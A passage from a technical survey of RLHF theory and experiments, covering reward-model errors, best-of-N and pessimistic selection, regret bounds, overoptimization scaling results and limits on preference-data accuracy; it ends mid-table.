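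Shi and colleagues also compare the two methods on finite data, with both classes correctly specified. If only k of d reward features matter, they prove that DPO's estimation error can be at least of order d/n, while reward learning that exploits the sparsity has an error of at most about √(k·log(d)/n). They conclude that RLHF needs less data but, as with the earlier bounds for sparse rewards, √(k·log(d)/n) is smaller than d/n only for small datasets.

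### Misspecification in the regret bound

The 2026 work of Hong and colleagues on online KL-regularised learning extends the logarithmic regret bound to a reward class that does not contain r*. Let ζ now be the worst-case approximation error of the class, ε∞ in the earlier notation. Their bound on the total regret over T rounds is of order

η · [d_E·log(N·T/δ) + T·ζ²].

The first term is the bound for a correctly specified class. Divided by T, it goes to zero as T grows, leaving an average regret of order ηζ² per round. With η = 5, that is 0.05 for ζ = 0.1 and 0.0005 for ζ = 0.01, ignoring constants. As in the quadratic bound, an approximation error ten times smaller reduces the regret it causes by a factor of a hundred.

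The learner has to know ζ in advance. Its bonus for each response is an uncertainty term plus ζ, capped at 1, and the proof requires a bonus large enough that the estimated reward never falls below the true one. If the developer sets ζ too low, this guarantee fails. If they set it too high, the bound contains the larger value. Hong and colleagues suggest trying a range of values and using a model-selection procedure to choose among them, which adds some regret. A developer would rarely know even the order of magnitude of ζ, because it is a maximum over all possible responses.

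Adding ζ to the bonus also seems too little to guarantee optimism. Suppose the features are d independent standard normal variables, and the true reward is ζ when the first feature is positive and −ζ when it is negative. The zero function is within ζ of the true reward everywhere, but with unlimited data from this distribution, least squares gives the first feature a weight of about 0.8ζ. A typical feature vector has length √d. For d = 4,096, the predicted reward for a vector of that length pointing entirely along the first feature is off by about 50ζ. A bonus large enough to cover such errors would multiply the Tζ² term by a factor of about d. The term would still be quadratic in ζ, but ζ would have to be much smaller for the same guarantee.

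The theorem also assumes numerical rewards with well-behaved noise, and Hong and colleagues leave preference feedback to future work. They note that KL regularisation may not be enough when reward errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that the probability of an error falls more slowly than exponentially as its size grows. The exponential weights then favour the responses with the largest errors, as they did with the one bad response in 10,000.

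## What do the rates imply for best-of-N and other selection methods?

Best-of-N exploits errors in a reward model much as policy training does, with N in the role of η. It can return a response only if that response is among the N draws, so the response's probability is at most N times its probability under the reference policy. Sessa, Dadashi and colleagues (2024), in *BOND*, derive the exact ratio, which is N·F^(N−1) if no single response is common, where F is the share of the reference policy's responses that r̂ scores no higher. With N = 10, the top-scoring response becomes ten times as likely and a response with the median score becomes about one-fiftieth as likely.

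The bad response from the earlier example appears once in 10,000 draws from the reference policy. Its true reward is 8 units below a typical answer's, but r̂ scores it above every other response.

| N | How often best-of-N returns the bad response | Loss in true reward |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1% | 0.008 |
| 100 | 1.0% | 0.08 |
| 1,000 | 9.5% | 0.76 |
| 10,000 | 63% | 5.1 |

By the coverage argument used earlier, the mean squared error over the responses that best-of-N returns is at most N times the squared reward error ε², so the average error is at most √(N·ε²). Here ε² is 0.01, so at N = 100 the bound is 1, but the actual average error is 0.1. An error of 1 unit on one response in 100 would give the same ε². If r̂ ranked those responses highest, best-of-100 would return one of them 63% of the time, so the average error would be 0.63. For a given squared error, the most damaging mistakes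 are those that appear about once in N draws, because rarer ones seldom come up and more common ones have to be smaller.

### Regret in true reward

A larger N also makes it more likely that the sample contains a good response. Huang and colleagues weigh this benefit against the error. Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the developer wants to match some comparison policy π_c. Coverage C is now the average of π_c(y)/π_ref(y) over π_c's own responses, which is never larger than the maximum ratio used earlier. Once N is large enough relative to C, the regret of best-of-N is, up to constants, at most

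C·log(1/ε)/N + √(N·ε²).

The proof compares best-of-N with rejection sampling that imitates π_c. The sampler draws responses from the reference policy and accepts each with probability π_c(y)/(M·π_ref(y)), capped at 1. The cap removes at most C/M of π_c's probability, and if M is somewhat smaller than N, the sampler almost always accepts a response within N draws. Best-of-N picks the response with the highest r̂ score from the same draws, so its average score is at least as high. Converting these scores into true rewards introduces an error of at most about √(N·ε²).

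Without the logarithm, the bound is smallest at N = (2C/ε)^(2/3), where it equals 3C/N and is therefore proportional to ε^(2/3). Huang and colleagues prove that best-of-N cannot achieve a better exponent, because for every N there is a problem with modest coverage where its regret is at least of order ε^(2/3), up to logarithms. Their lower bound for all selection methods is only √(C·ε²)/4, which is proportional to ε. At ε = 0.01, ε^(2/3) is about 0.046, so best-of-N may have much higher regret than the best possible method.

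The gap closes if no response is more than a modest factor C∞ more likely under π_c than under the reference policy. The term C/N then becomes exp(−N/C∞), and the best achievable regret is about √(C∞·ε²), up to a logarithm. This condition holds when answers are either right or wrong. If the reference policy is right half the time, a policy that gives only the reference policy's correct answers makes each of them twice as likely, so C and C∞ are both 2. For long open-ended answers, C∞ can be very large even when C is small.

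### The best N for a given number of comparisons

We combine these bounds with the earlier error curve, 100/n + 0.0001. The table uses C = 2 and omits constants and logarithms, so it shows how the quantities change with n rather than the values a developer should expect.

| Comparisons n | Squared error ε² | Best N | Regret | Best N, right-or-wrong rewards | Regret, right-or-wrong rewards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
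| 10,000 | 0.0101 | 12 | 0.51 | 6 | 0.30 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0002 | 43 | 0.14 | 11 | 0.051 |
| 100,000,000 | 0.000101 | 54 | 0.11 | 12 | 0.037 |

With no approximation error, the best N in the last row would be 252 and the regret 0.024 for general rewards. The best N would grow as n^(1/3) and regret would fall as n^(−1/3), so cutting regret to a tenth would take a thousand times as many comparisons. With the approximation error of 0.0001, the best N is only 54 and the regret 0.11, even with unlimited comparisons.

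At 10,000 comparisons, the guaranteed regret bound of 0.51 is not useful. When C is 2, the average rewards of π_c and the reference policy differ by at most 0.5, so a single draw from the reference policy already has an expected regret of at most 0.5.

The choice of N doesn't have to be precise. With a million comparisons, the bound is about 0.16 at both N = 20 and N = 100, not much above its minimum of 0.14. But it reaches 0.45 at N = 1,000, so a developer who uses as many candidates as the budget allows can lose most of the benefit.

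### Pessimistic rejection sampling

In best-of-N, the same number sets how widely the developer searches and how strongly the developer trusts r̂. Huang and colleagues separate the two with an algorithm that has a second parameter, β:

1. Draw N responses from the reference policy and score them with r̂.
2. Find the cutoff λ at which the weights w(y) = max(0, (r̂(y) − λ)/β) average 1 over these responses.
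3. Draw new responses one at a time and accept each with probability w(y)/M, where M = (1 − λ)/β is the largest weight any response could have. Return the first response that passes.
4. If none of N new responses passes, draw one more and return it whatever its score.

Suppose step 1 gives five responses with scores of 0.2, 0.4, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9, and β is 0.2. The cutoff is then 0.375 and M is 3.125. In step 3, responses with these scores would pass with probabilities of 0%, 4%, 20%, 52% and 84%. A slightly higher score gives a response only a slightly better chance, whereas in best-of-N it can determine which response is selected. M also limits how much more likely any response can become, and it doesn't keep growing with N.

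With enough draws, the result approaches the policy with the highest value of

(average of r̂ under π) − (β/2)·C_π,

where C_π is the average of π(y)/π_ref(y) under π. This is another form of pessimism. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the average reward error under π is at most √(C_π·ε²), which in turn is at most (β/2)·C_π + ε²/(2β). The penalised score therefore never exceeds the true value of π by more than ε²/(2β). Comparing the chosen policy with π_c then gives

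regret ≤ √(C·ε²) + (β/2)·C + ε²/(2β),

which is 2√(C·ε²) when β = ε/√C. For the three dataset sizes in the table, this comes to 0.28, 0.040 and 0.028. The algorithm only approximates this policy, so its constants are larger, but its regret is proportional to ε and matches the lower bound for all methods.

It needs about √C/ε draws, up to a logarithmic factor, which gives 14, 100 and 141 for the same three sizes. Huang and colleagues prove that no method can reach the optimal regret with fewer than order 1/ε draws. Extra draws do no harm because, for a fixed β, the guarantee still holds for any larger N.

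The developer still has to choose β without knowing C or ε. Setting β too large or too small by a factor of two raises the bound by only 12.5%, but an error of a factor of ten roughly triples it.

### Regret in win rate

Sriraman and Block reach a more favourable conclusion about best-of-N by measuring regret in win rate against the reference policy and the reward model's quality by its pairwise ordering error, written ρ here. They prove that the regret is, up to constants, at most

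N·ρ·log(1/ρ) + E_M(π_c‖π_ref), with M = N/log(1/ρ).

E_M is the part of π_c's probability that lies above M times the reference policy's, summed over all responses. A policy that makes no response more than M times as likely as the reference policy does cannot reproduce this part, which is at most C/(4M). The first term comes from how often r̂ and r* disagree about the winner when a policy's response is compared with one from the reference policy. This rate is ρ if both responses come from the reference policy. Best-of-N makes each response at most N times as likely, so its rate is at most N·ρ.

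Without constants and logarithms, the bound is N·ρ + C/N. With C = 2 and an ordering error ρ of 2%, the best N is 10 and the regret is 0.4. With an ordering error of 0.02%, the best N is 100 and the regret is 0.04. Sriraman and Block also prove that every selection method has a worst-case regret at least on the order of the minimum of M·ρ + E_M over M. Best-of-N with a well-chosen N matches this up to a logarithmic factor, so no method can have a much lower worst-case regret in this setting.

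The two papers are consistent because a small squared error and a small ordering error provide different information. If ε is small, the gaps between scores are informative. A response that r̂ scores far above the others is probably better, so pessimistic sampling gives it much more weight than it would give one that is barely ahead. A small ordering error makes only the ranking informative, and the ranking is all that best-of-N uses.

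Win rate also limits how much a rare response can count. Suppose one response in 1,000 has a true reward of 1,000, all the others have rewards between 0 and 1, and r̂ correctly orders the others but puts this response last. The ordering error is only 0.2%. With a perfect reward model, best-of-10 would return the exceptional response 1% of the time, so the mistake lowers expected reward by about 10 but win rate by at most 1 percentage point. Sriraman and Block prove that, if rewards have no upper limit, no method can guarantee low regret in expected reward from a small ordering error. For right-or-wrong rewards, the two measures don't conflict, because a difference in win rate is exactly half the difference in expected reward, and both papers find tuned best-of-N close to optimal.

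Which analysis applies depends on the developer's goal. Expected reward is the better measure if an occasional disastrous or brilliant answer matters in proportion to how bad or good it is. If people will judge the system by choosing between pairs of answers, win rate is closer to the goal.

### Drawing from the top 1/M

In the win-rate setting, best-of-N can still get worse as N grows, because N·ρ grows without bound. Sriraman and Block prevent this with a simpler rule than pessimistic sampling. The developer draws N candidates, keeps the N/M with the highest scores (rounded up), and returns one of those at random. With M = 10 and N = 1,000, the response is drawn from the 100 highest-scoring candidates.

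For large N, the rule makes no response more than M times likelier. The response that r̂ wrongly ranks first, which appears once in 10,000 draws, then comes up about once in 1,000 answers when M is 10. Best-of-N returns it 63% of the time when N is 10,000. The regret is, up to constants, at most

E_M(π_c‖π_ref) + M·ρ + 1/N,

so extra candidates can only reduce the bound. If people compare the answers with those of some other model instead of the reference policy, the bound on the damage from ordering errors also grows with the largest ratio between that model's probabilities and the reference policy's. The last term then falls only as √(M/N).

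Because the top-1/M rule uses only ranks, it is unaffected by how r̂ stretches its scores, whereas pessimistic sampling is affected. Sriraman and Block construct problems where pessimistic sampling, even with the best β, has a win-rate regret any number of times larger than that of the top-1/M rule. But the developer has to choose M, which is no easier than choosing N, and Sriraman and Block expect ordinary best-of-N to remain more common.

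### Why best-of-N can beat its guarantee

The linear rewards that Pukdee and colleagues fitted to public datasets ordered between 74% and 82% of test pairs correctly. If the ordering error ρ is 20%, N·ρ reaches 1 at N = 5, even without the logarithm. A win rate cannot fall by more than 1, so the guarantee rules nothing out for N ≥ 5, although developers find larger values of N useful.

The guarantee has to hold even when errors fall where they do the most damage. Suppose r̂ ranks the worst 11.3% of responses above all the others. Its ordering error is then 20%, and best-of-20 returns one of these responses 91% of the time. Suppose instead that true and learned rewards are jointly normal with correlation 0.81, which also gives an ordering error of 20%. The win rate against a single draw from the reference policy is then roughly as follows.

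| N | Perfect reward model | 20% ordering error, normal distribution |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 83% | 77% |
| 100 | 99% | 95% |

In the normal case, best-of-N keeps improving as N grows and loses only a few points to the reward model's errors, because most of them are between responses of nearly equal quality. If best-of-N works well with a reward model that is wrong about one pair in five, the model's errors must be closer to this pattern than to the worst case, at least for the values of N that the developer has tried. The pattern may be different at larger N, where the selected responses are rarer and score higher.

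Near-ties also affect how quickly win rate improves with data. If reward errors are normal and shrink at the usual rate, ρ falls as 1/√n, and the bound 2√(C·ρ) falls only as n^(−1/4). Actual regret may fall much faster, because the bound counts every reversed pair in full, even near-ties.

A developer who can measure true reward on a sample of responses might increase N until true reward starts to fall, but this can mean stopping too early, because true reward can rise again at larger N. Suppose the true reward is 0 for the half of responses that r̂ ranks lowest, 1 for those between the 50th and 99th percentiles, 0 for those between the 99th and 99.9th, and 1 for the top 0.1%. The average true reward of best-of-N is then 0.93 at N = 6, 0.30 at N = 250 and 0.99 at N = 5,000. This contradicts a theorem in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues,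 2025) that would support the developer's approach. According to the theorem, for any bounded, non-negative true reward function, the true reward of best-of-N either moves in one direction as N grows or changes direction exactly once.

As N grows, the expected true reward of the selected response can't change direction more often than the average true reward does as we move up r̂'s ranking. If that average rises up to some percentile and falls after it, there is at most one turning point in N, and a developer can find it by searching. Khalaf and colleagues give an algorithm that finds it using a sample of responses with both learned and true scores.

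### Softer selection

Soft best-of-N draws N candidates and returns one, chosen with probability proportional to exp(η·r̂). At η = 0 it is a single random draw, and as η grows it approaches ordinary best-of-N. For a fixed η and a large N, it approaches the KL-regularised policy that reinforcement learning would produce at the same η, so the regret bounds for that policy carry over.

Aminian, Shenfeld and colleagues (2025), in *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens*, prove that its KL divergence from the reference policy is at most the logarithm of

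N/(1 + (N − 1)·e^(−η)),

for rewards between 0 and 1. The same expression limits how much likelier any response can become. With η = 3, it is 6.9 for N = 10, 16.9 for N = 100 and never more than e³, or about 20. Soft best-of-N is therefore protected twice, by a small N and by a small η. The protection has a price, because even with a perfect r̂ it sometimes returns a candidate that isn't the best.

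Aminian and colleagues also bound the regret. Their bound for ordinary best-of-N contains the largest reward error on any response. The bound for soft best-of-N replaces this with an average that gives large errors more weight as η rises, and adds a term of order 1/η because the method does not always choose the top candidate. They conclude that smoothing can help when r̂ is poor. However, both bounds also contain a factor of 1/√p, where p is the reference policy's probability of producing the response that r̂ scores highest. This makes the theorem weakest when that response is a rare mistake, which is the case smoothing is meant to address. If the mistake occurs once in 10,000 draws, the factor is 100. With an error of 1 on that response and none elsewhere, the soft bound exceeds 5 at η = 5, although the regret cannot exceed 1.

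To compare the rules in the table, we tune them to be equally aggressive, so that the response each one returns has an average r̂ score of 0.9. We assume that r̂'s scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1 under the reference policy, and that every rule except best-of-N has many candidates to choose from.

| Rule | Setting | Largest increase in a response's probability | Average increase C_π | KL divergence |
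|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-N | N = 9 | 9 times | 4.8 times | 1.31 |
| Random draw from the top 1/M | M = 5 | 5 times | 5.0 times | 1.61 |
| Soft best-of-N | η = 10 | 10 times | 5.0 times | 1.30 |
| Pessimistic sampling | β = 0.045 | 6.7 times | 4.4 times | 1.40 |

Each of the three tuned alternatives is best in one column. The top-1/M rule has the smallest maximum, which matters for ordering error, and pessimistic sampling has the smallest average, which matters for squared error. Soft best-of-N has the smallest KL divergence, but ordinary best-of-N is almost as good. Best-of-Poisson, from Khalaf and colleagues, comes even closer. It draws the number of candidates from a Poisson distribution and adds one, and for evenly spread scores its KL divergence is within 0.007 of the minimum. *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP* (2026), a paper on combining several reward models, cautions that ordinary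 best-of-N does not always approximate the KL-regularised policy this closely when N is finite.

The worst-case average error, √(C_π·ε²), is between 2.1ε and 2.2ε for all four rules. So when scores are evenly spread, how hard the developer selects matters far more than which rule they use.

The rules can perform differently under other score distributions. *Best-of-Tails* (Hsu, Lei and Chen, 2026) decomposes the regret of any rule that reweights responses by their scores into a gain in r̂, an error term of √(C_π·ε²), and a few terms for coverage and sampling. When most responses already score close to the maximum, there is little to gain. For example, if the average score before selection is 0.9 out of 1, best-of-9 can raise it by at most 0.1, but at ε = 0.1 errors could add 0.22 to the regret. Hard selection can gain more when high scores are rare. *Best-of-Tails* therefore estimates the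 shape of the upper tail of the score distribution for each prompt, and uses it to move between the exponential weights of soft best-of-N and the linear weights of pessimistic sampling. This adapts selection to the possible gain in r̂, but we can't tell from scores alone whether the true reward would rise too.

### Repeated rounds of selecting and retraining

A developer can train the policy to imitate best-of-N responses, then draw one response per prompt instead of N. Sessa and colleagues do this repeatedly, each time selecting from the newly trained policy. They point out that applying best-of-N to a best-of-N policy is the same as applying best-of-N² to the original. After k rounds, the result is best-of-N^k, and a response can be up to N^k times as likely as it was under the original policy.

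A modest N can therefore reach the harmful range quickly. The table uses the earlier bound for a million comparisons, with four candidates per round. It assumes that each round of training reproduces the selected distribution exactly and that the developer never updates r̂.

| Rounds | Equivalent N | Bound on regret |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 0.53 |
| 2 | 16 | 0.18 |
| 3 | 64 | 0.14 |
| 4 | 256 | 0.23 |
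| 5 | 1,024 | 0.45 |
| 6 | 4,096 | 0.91 |

Three rounds are best. The developer can't tell from the sampling budget that going past three is worse, because the budget is four candidates per prompt in every round.

Yang, Mei and colleagues (2024), in *Faster WIND*, show that without any restraint, the process ends with a policy that gives only the responses r̂ scores highest. They also study a version that mixes the reference policy back in after each round. The new policy is a weighted geometric mean of the best-of-N policy, the current policy and the reference policy, rescaled so that its probabilities add up to 1. They prove that, for suitable weights, this version converges to an equilibrium in which the policy balances winning against itself with staying close to the reference policy.

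Convergence alone does not guarantee that the policy stays close. If no single response is common, every round turns a policy equivalent to best-of-m into one equivalent to best-of-m′, where

m′ = (N·a + b)·m + c,

and a, b and c are the weights on the best-of-N, current and reference policies. The sequence settles at a moderate value only if c is larger than (N − 1)·a. With N = 4 and weights of 10%, 50% and 40%, it approaches the equivalent of best-of-4 and stays there however many rounds follow. With weights of 20%, 50% and 30%, m grows by at least 30% per round. It passes 43, the best N for a million comparisons, in round 12, and keeps growing until the policy gives little except r̂'s favourites.

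Selection also compounds with other uses of the same reward model. If KL-regularised training with η = 3 has made a response 20 times as likely, best-of-10 on the trained policy can make it 200 times as likely as under the original reference policy. *An Energy-Based Perspective on Machine Learning* (2026) describes methods that train a policy so that best-of-N will work well on it. For those methods, the relevant ratio is the one after both training and selection.

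### Choosing among trained models

Developers also use reward models to choose between language models, such as versions trained with different settings. They have each version answer the same prompts, average the scores and keep the version with the highest average. This is safer in one respect than choosing individual responses, because if a model gives the bad response as rarely as the reference policy does, once in 10,000 draws, that response raises the model's average score by only 0.0002 and would hardly ever decide the choice.

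Sampling noise is a minor problem here. With 20 models and 10,000 independent comparisons for each, all the estimated win rates are within 1.8 percentage points of their long-run values with 95% probability. With 2,000 models, they are within 2.4 points. More test prompts reduce this noise but not the reward model's own errors, which also affect the long-run values.

A lemma by Sriraman and Block bounds those errors. For any policy π and any M, the win rate according to r̂ differs from the true win rate by at most M·ρ + E_M(π‖π_ref). Suppose ρ is 1% and neither of two models makes any response more than five times likelier than the reference policy does. Each win rate is then off by at most 5 points, so if their win rates according to r̂ are 60% and 72%, the second model is better. But if the second model was trained against r̂ and makes some responses up to 20 times likelier, its true win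 rate could be as low as 52%, and the comparison is inconclusive.

This bound depends on how far each candidate model has moved from the reference policy, not on the number of candidates. Choosing by score alone favours models that have moved far in directions r̂ scores highly, and those models' scores are the least reliable. A developer could subtract M·ρ from each win rate before comparing them, as in the pessimistic methods, but for whole language models M is usually far too large for this to help. If a model makes every token of a 200-token answer 5% more likely than the reference policy does, the complete answer is about 17,000 times more likely.

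Errors that affect all candidate models equally cancel out, so the ranking can be right even when every score is wrong. Errors that differ between models can change the ranking. If r̂ depends only on length and gives long answers higher scores, it ranks the model with the highest share of long answers first, whether or not those answers are correct.

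## What have experiments with growing preference data found?

Testing these predictions requires measuring the true reward on thousands of responses, which is too expensive with people. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) therefore replaced the human labellers with a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters. They used it to label which of two responses was better, then fitted smaller reward models to those labels. As they optimised harder against a fitted reward, the gold score first rose and then fell, an effect known as overoptimization. For best-of-N, the gain in gold score followed αx − βx², where x is the square root of the KL divergence from the reference policy. They chose this formula using results up to N = 1,000 and then confirmed it up to N = 60,000.

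They found no equally clean formula for how α and β depend on the number of comparisons. Below about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than chance. Above that, more data raised the gold score and reduced overoptimization. Training on the same comparisons four times instead of once made no difference, but using four times as many comparisons helped substantially, so performance was limited by the amount of data rather than the number of training steps.

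### A gain that grows with the logarithm of the data

Aouad and colleagues propose that if a developer has n comparisons and keeps the policy within a KL divergence K of the reference policy, the largest possible gain in true reward is of order √min(log n, K).

They derive it from a deliberately simple model. Every response has an independent, normally distributed reward with standard deviation s, and each response suits a given prompt with probability a. The reference policy picks a suitable response without knowing the rewards. The gain of any other policy is then at most

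s · √(2 · min{K, log(1 + 2an)}).

The limit from K follows from a general inequality. If R is a response's reward minus the mean, then for any t > 0 the average of R under the new policy is at most

K/t + (1/t) · log(average of e^(tR) under the reference policy).

For normal rewards the second term is at most ts²/2, and the best choice of t gives s√(2K).

The number of comparisons, n, limits the gain because the developer knows nothing about responses that weren't compared, and choosing one of them gains nothing on average. The comparisons involve at most 2n different responses, of which about 2an suit the prompt. The best of m independent normal rewards is on average at most s√(2 log m) above the mean, so with m = 2an the average gain is at most about s√(2 log(2an)).

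To show that a policy can achieve a gain of this order, Aouad and colleagues compare every pair among √(2n) responses (774 responses for n = 300,000 comparisons). If the labels are noise-free, this gives the full ranking. With Bradley–Terry labels, they rank responses by share of wins, and the resulting loss goes to zero as n grows. The policy then draws about e^K suitable responses from this set and returns the highest-ranked one. Since log √n is half of log n, the gain is within a factor of about √2 of the upper bound when K and n are large.

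The formula implies very slow growth. If every response suits every prompt (a = 1) and K is large enough not to limit the bound, going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons raises the bound from 3.77 to 5.16 standard deviations, a 37% increase for 500 times the data. That increase requires a KL divergence K of 13.3, which best-of-N reaches only at about 1.6 million candidates. At N = 8,192, K is 8.0 and the bound grows by only 6%. With less overlap, the bound starts lower and grows faster, rising from 1.26 to 3.58 if a is 1 in 1,000.

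This slow growth is consistent with the d/n error rate, because it comes from the rarity of very good responses. A response at least 3 standard deviations above the mean appears about once in 741 draws, and one at least 4 above appears about once in 31,600. When rewards are independent, comparing two responses gives no information about any other, so the developer has to find the rare ones by comparing them. In a linear class, all responses share the same d weights, so once n is far above d, the developer can score new responses accurately without comparing them. The gain then soon approaches its KL limit, s√(2K).

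### How well the formula fits

Aouad and colleagues tested the formula with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and reward models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. They used a small language model to generate 600 responses to each of 1,000 Chatbot Arena prompts, then paired the responses to get 300 comparisons per prompt. The datasets ranged from 600 comparisons on two prompts to 300,000 on all 1,000.

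They then used each fitted reward to select among 8,192 responses to each of 128 new prompts, either by best-of-N or by tilting, which is equivalent to soft best-of-N with all 8,192 responses as candidates. For every reward model, they recorded the highest average gold reward at any N or η. They then fitted a constant plus a multiple of each candidate formula to the results for ten dataset sizes. The table gives the share of variance each fit explained in four of their ten settings.

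| Reward model | Labels | Method | √log n | log n | √n | n |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | Noise-free | Best-of-N | 0.992 | 0.990 | 0.803 | 0.571 |
| 0.6B | Bradley–Terry | Best-of-N | 0.951 | 0.954 | 0.775 | 0.537 |
| 1.7B | Bradley–Terry | Best-of-N | 0.963 | 0.957 | 0.743 | 0.511 |
| 4B | Noise-free | Tilting | 0.970 | 0.963 | 0.721 | 0.476 |

With noise-free labels, √log n explains 97% to 99% of the variance in every setting. With Bradley–Terry labels, which reversed a third of the choices, it explains 95% to 96%. Growth proportional to n or √n clearly does not fit.

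The case against log n is much weaker. Statistical tests favour √log n for the two larger reward models with noise-free labels, but not for the 0.6B model. When matched at both ends of the range, the two formulas differ by at most about 4% of the total rise. The theory doesn't settle the choice either, because √log n comes from assuming a normal distribution. With an exponential upper tail, the best of m draws would grow as log m. Aouad and colleagues checked the gold rewards for four prompts and found that they were skewed towards low values rather than normal.

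The experiment also differs from the theory because all the test prompts were new, so none of their responses had appeared in a comparison. Read literally, the model then has a = 0 and allows no gain. The gains came from generalisation by the networks, which the model represents only through a, a parameter that Aouad and colleagues call a stylised measure of it. The formula is therefore better supported as a description of these curves than as an explanation of them. The number of prompts also grew in step with n, so the curves can't separate the value of more comparisons from the value of more varied prompts. Aouad and colleagues also chose the best N using the gold reward, which a developer does not have.

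### Do the small reward models reach a plateau?

The curves show no sign that misspecification stops the 0.6B model's progress up to 300,000 comparisons, though it should eventually, because a 0.6B model probably can't reproduce the scores of a 70B model exactly. With noise-free labels and tilting, √n explains 79.5% of the variance for the 0.6B model but 72.1% for the 4B model, and log n and n also fit the larger model less well. This suggests that the larger model's gains flatten sooner than the smaller model's, perhaps because it learns more from the first few thousand comparisons.

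But the data can't rule out a ceiling. Aouad and colleagues compared only formulas that grow without limit. A curve of the form A − B·n^(−0.1) has a limit, but when it is matched to the √log n curve at both ends, the two differ by at most 4% of the total rise. The curve with a limit would level off at about 2.2 times the rise seen in the experiment. Telling the two apart would take far more data or much less noise. A fixed pool of 8,192 responses also imposes a ceiling, because even a perfect reward model can only return the best response in the pool.

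### When more candidates make the answer worse

Huang and colleagues measured overoptimization on problems with known answers, so they needed no gold model. Their reference policy was Phi-3-Mini, a small language model, and they used four public reward models to select among its answers. GSM8K contains school mathematics problems, MATH contains competition mathematics problems, and the MMLU questions cover mathematics and chemistry. The table shows the percentage change in accuracy relative to the reference policy when N is 8,192.

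| Reward model | Parameters | GSM8K | MMLU | MATH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OASST | 1.4B | −5.6 | −5.6 | +3.3 |
| Gemma-RM | 2B | +4.1 | +7.6 | +15.4 |
| Llama-RM | 3B | +12.1 | +25.4 | +41.7 |
| Armo-RM | 7B | +13.1 | +16.2 | +21.7 |

With OASST on GSM8K, accuracy first rises with N and then falls, while the learned reward keeps rising. The best reward models still give large gains at the same N. The MMLU figures are uncertain by about 6 points, so the loss there may be due to chance. The reward models differ in training data as well as size, so the table doesn't show which matters.

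Pessimistic sampling turned the loss of 5.6% on GSM8K into a gain of 0.9%, but made little difference with the two strongest reward models. Huang and colleagues tuned its β but kept N at 8,192, so some of its advantage may come from the tuning. They suspect that the two methods often differ little because the answers are either right or wrong.

In the model behind the √log n formula, stronger optimisation can stop raising the true reward but never lowers it, because the reward estimates equal the average true reward given the data. Gao and colleagues prove that the true reward doesn't fall either if it is normally distributed and the learned reward adds independent normal noise. It keeps rising as a fixed fraction of the learned reward. A fall requires some other pattern of error, such as large mistakes concentrated among the highest-scoring responses.

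Newer reward models seem to make fewer such mistakes. Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Skywork-Reward-V2*, tested eight reward models on five best-of-N tasks with checkable answers. Performance kept improving as N grew in every case except one, a 1.7B model on difficult science questions.

### Accuracy on human preferences

Experiments with real preferences have no gold score, so most report accuracy on labelled pairs. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) found that accuracy on helpfulness data grew roughly with the logarithm of the dataset size. If the logarithms in the paper's formula are natural, ten times as much data adds 3.5 percentage points of accuracy, and a model ten times as large adds 1.6. This kind of formula did not fit the curves from a second dataset, of preferences between summaries.

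The largest recent experiment shows that the result depends on the test. Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *WorldPM*, trained reward models of 1.5 to 72 billion parameters on 15 million pairs of answers from StackExchange, a question-and-answer site, using users' votes as labels. They tracked the log loss on three kinds of test from other sources:

| Test | 1.5B | 7B | 72B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting deliberately flawed answers | Falls | Falls | Falls |
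| Telling right answers from wrong ones | No improvement | Falls on some tests, rises on harder ones | Falls |
| Matching the preferences of people or GPT-4 | No improvement | No improvement | No improvement |

The result in the middle row looks like misspecification, since more data helped only when the model was large enough. But the test pairs also differ from the training pairs, so a small model may instead have generalised badly.

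In the last row, even the largest model did not improve. Wang and colleagues suspect that forum voters and the evaluators have conflicting tastes, and they traced part of the conflict to style. Early in training, the reward model was right on 82% of held-out forum pairs in which the longer answer won, but on only 57% of those in which the shorter one won. More data improved accuracy on the pairs won by the shorter answer and barely changed it on the others. The model relied less on length as it learned, while some evaluators still favoured long answers. Adjusting for style made the 72B model better than the 7B model on most of these tests, but more data still didn't help, and Wang and colleagues did not determine why.

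The conflict also affects how well the reward model selects responses. Wang and colleagues used the 72B model to pick the best of 256 responses and had AI judges evaluate its choices. On Alpaca Eval, which tends to favour long answers, scores peaked at about 600,000 training pairs. On Arena Hard, where the judge is told to value concise answers, scores kept improving until about 10 million. More votes brought the reward model closer to forum users' preferences, which helped only to the extent that the judge shared those preferences.

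Label quality also matters. Liu, Zeng and colleagues added 12 million unchecked pairs from public datasets to a small, carefully chosen set and got no improvement over the small set alone. When they first filtered the pairs and corrected some labels, performance kept rising as they added more data. An 8B model trained on about 290,000 of the curated pairs beat the best earlier open reward model, which had 70B parameters.

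The source of the pairs can matter as much as their number. In the four-dataset test by Pukdee and colleagues, accuracy varied by up to 8 percentage points depending on the source. By the 2022 formula, an 8-point gain would take about 230 times as much data, although the formula comes from a different setting. Pukdee and colleagues attribute the low scores of HH-RLHF and PKU-SafeRLHF to their focus on safety, since the test pairs cover general instructions. SHP had higher connectivity than UltraFeedback but scored lower, which they attribute to UltraFeedback's larger learned margins. However, UltraFeedback also had an advantage because the test pairs came from it.

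*CDRRM* (2026) trains a language model to judge answers against written criteria. Its performance rose markedly between 1,000 and 3,000 training examples, then stayed level up to 20,000. A judge of this kind starts from a model that can already compare answers, so a few thousand examples may be all it needs to learn the task. But the criteria or the labels could also be limiting performance, and the curve alone isn't enough to tell which explanation is right.

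### Does disagreement between labellers set the ceiling?

Researchers often attribute a plateau in accuracy to disagreement between labellers. In *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026), three experts judged each of 5,651 pairs of research reports. Two experts agreed 71.4% of the time, and the paper treats this figure as a practical upper bound on accuracy. Because its own model reached 65.7%, the paper concludes that most of the remaining error comes from ambiguous pairs.

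Agreement between two people is not an upper bound, however. A model can always predict the more popular choice, while a second labeller sometimes makes the less popular one. The true ceiling depends on how the disagreement is spread over the pairs:

| Pattern that gives 71.4% agreement | Best accuracy against one labeller | Best accuracy against a majority of three |
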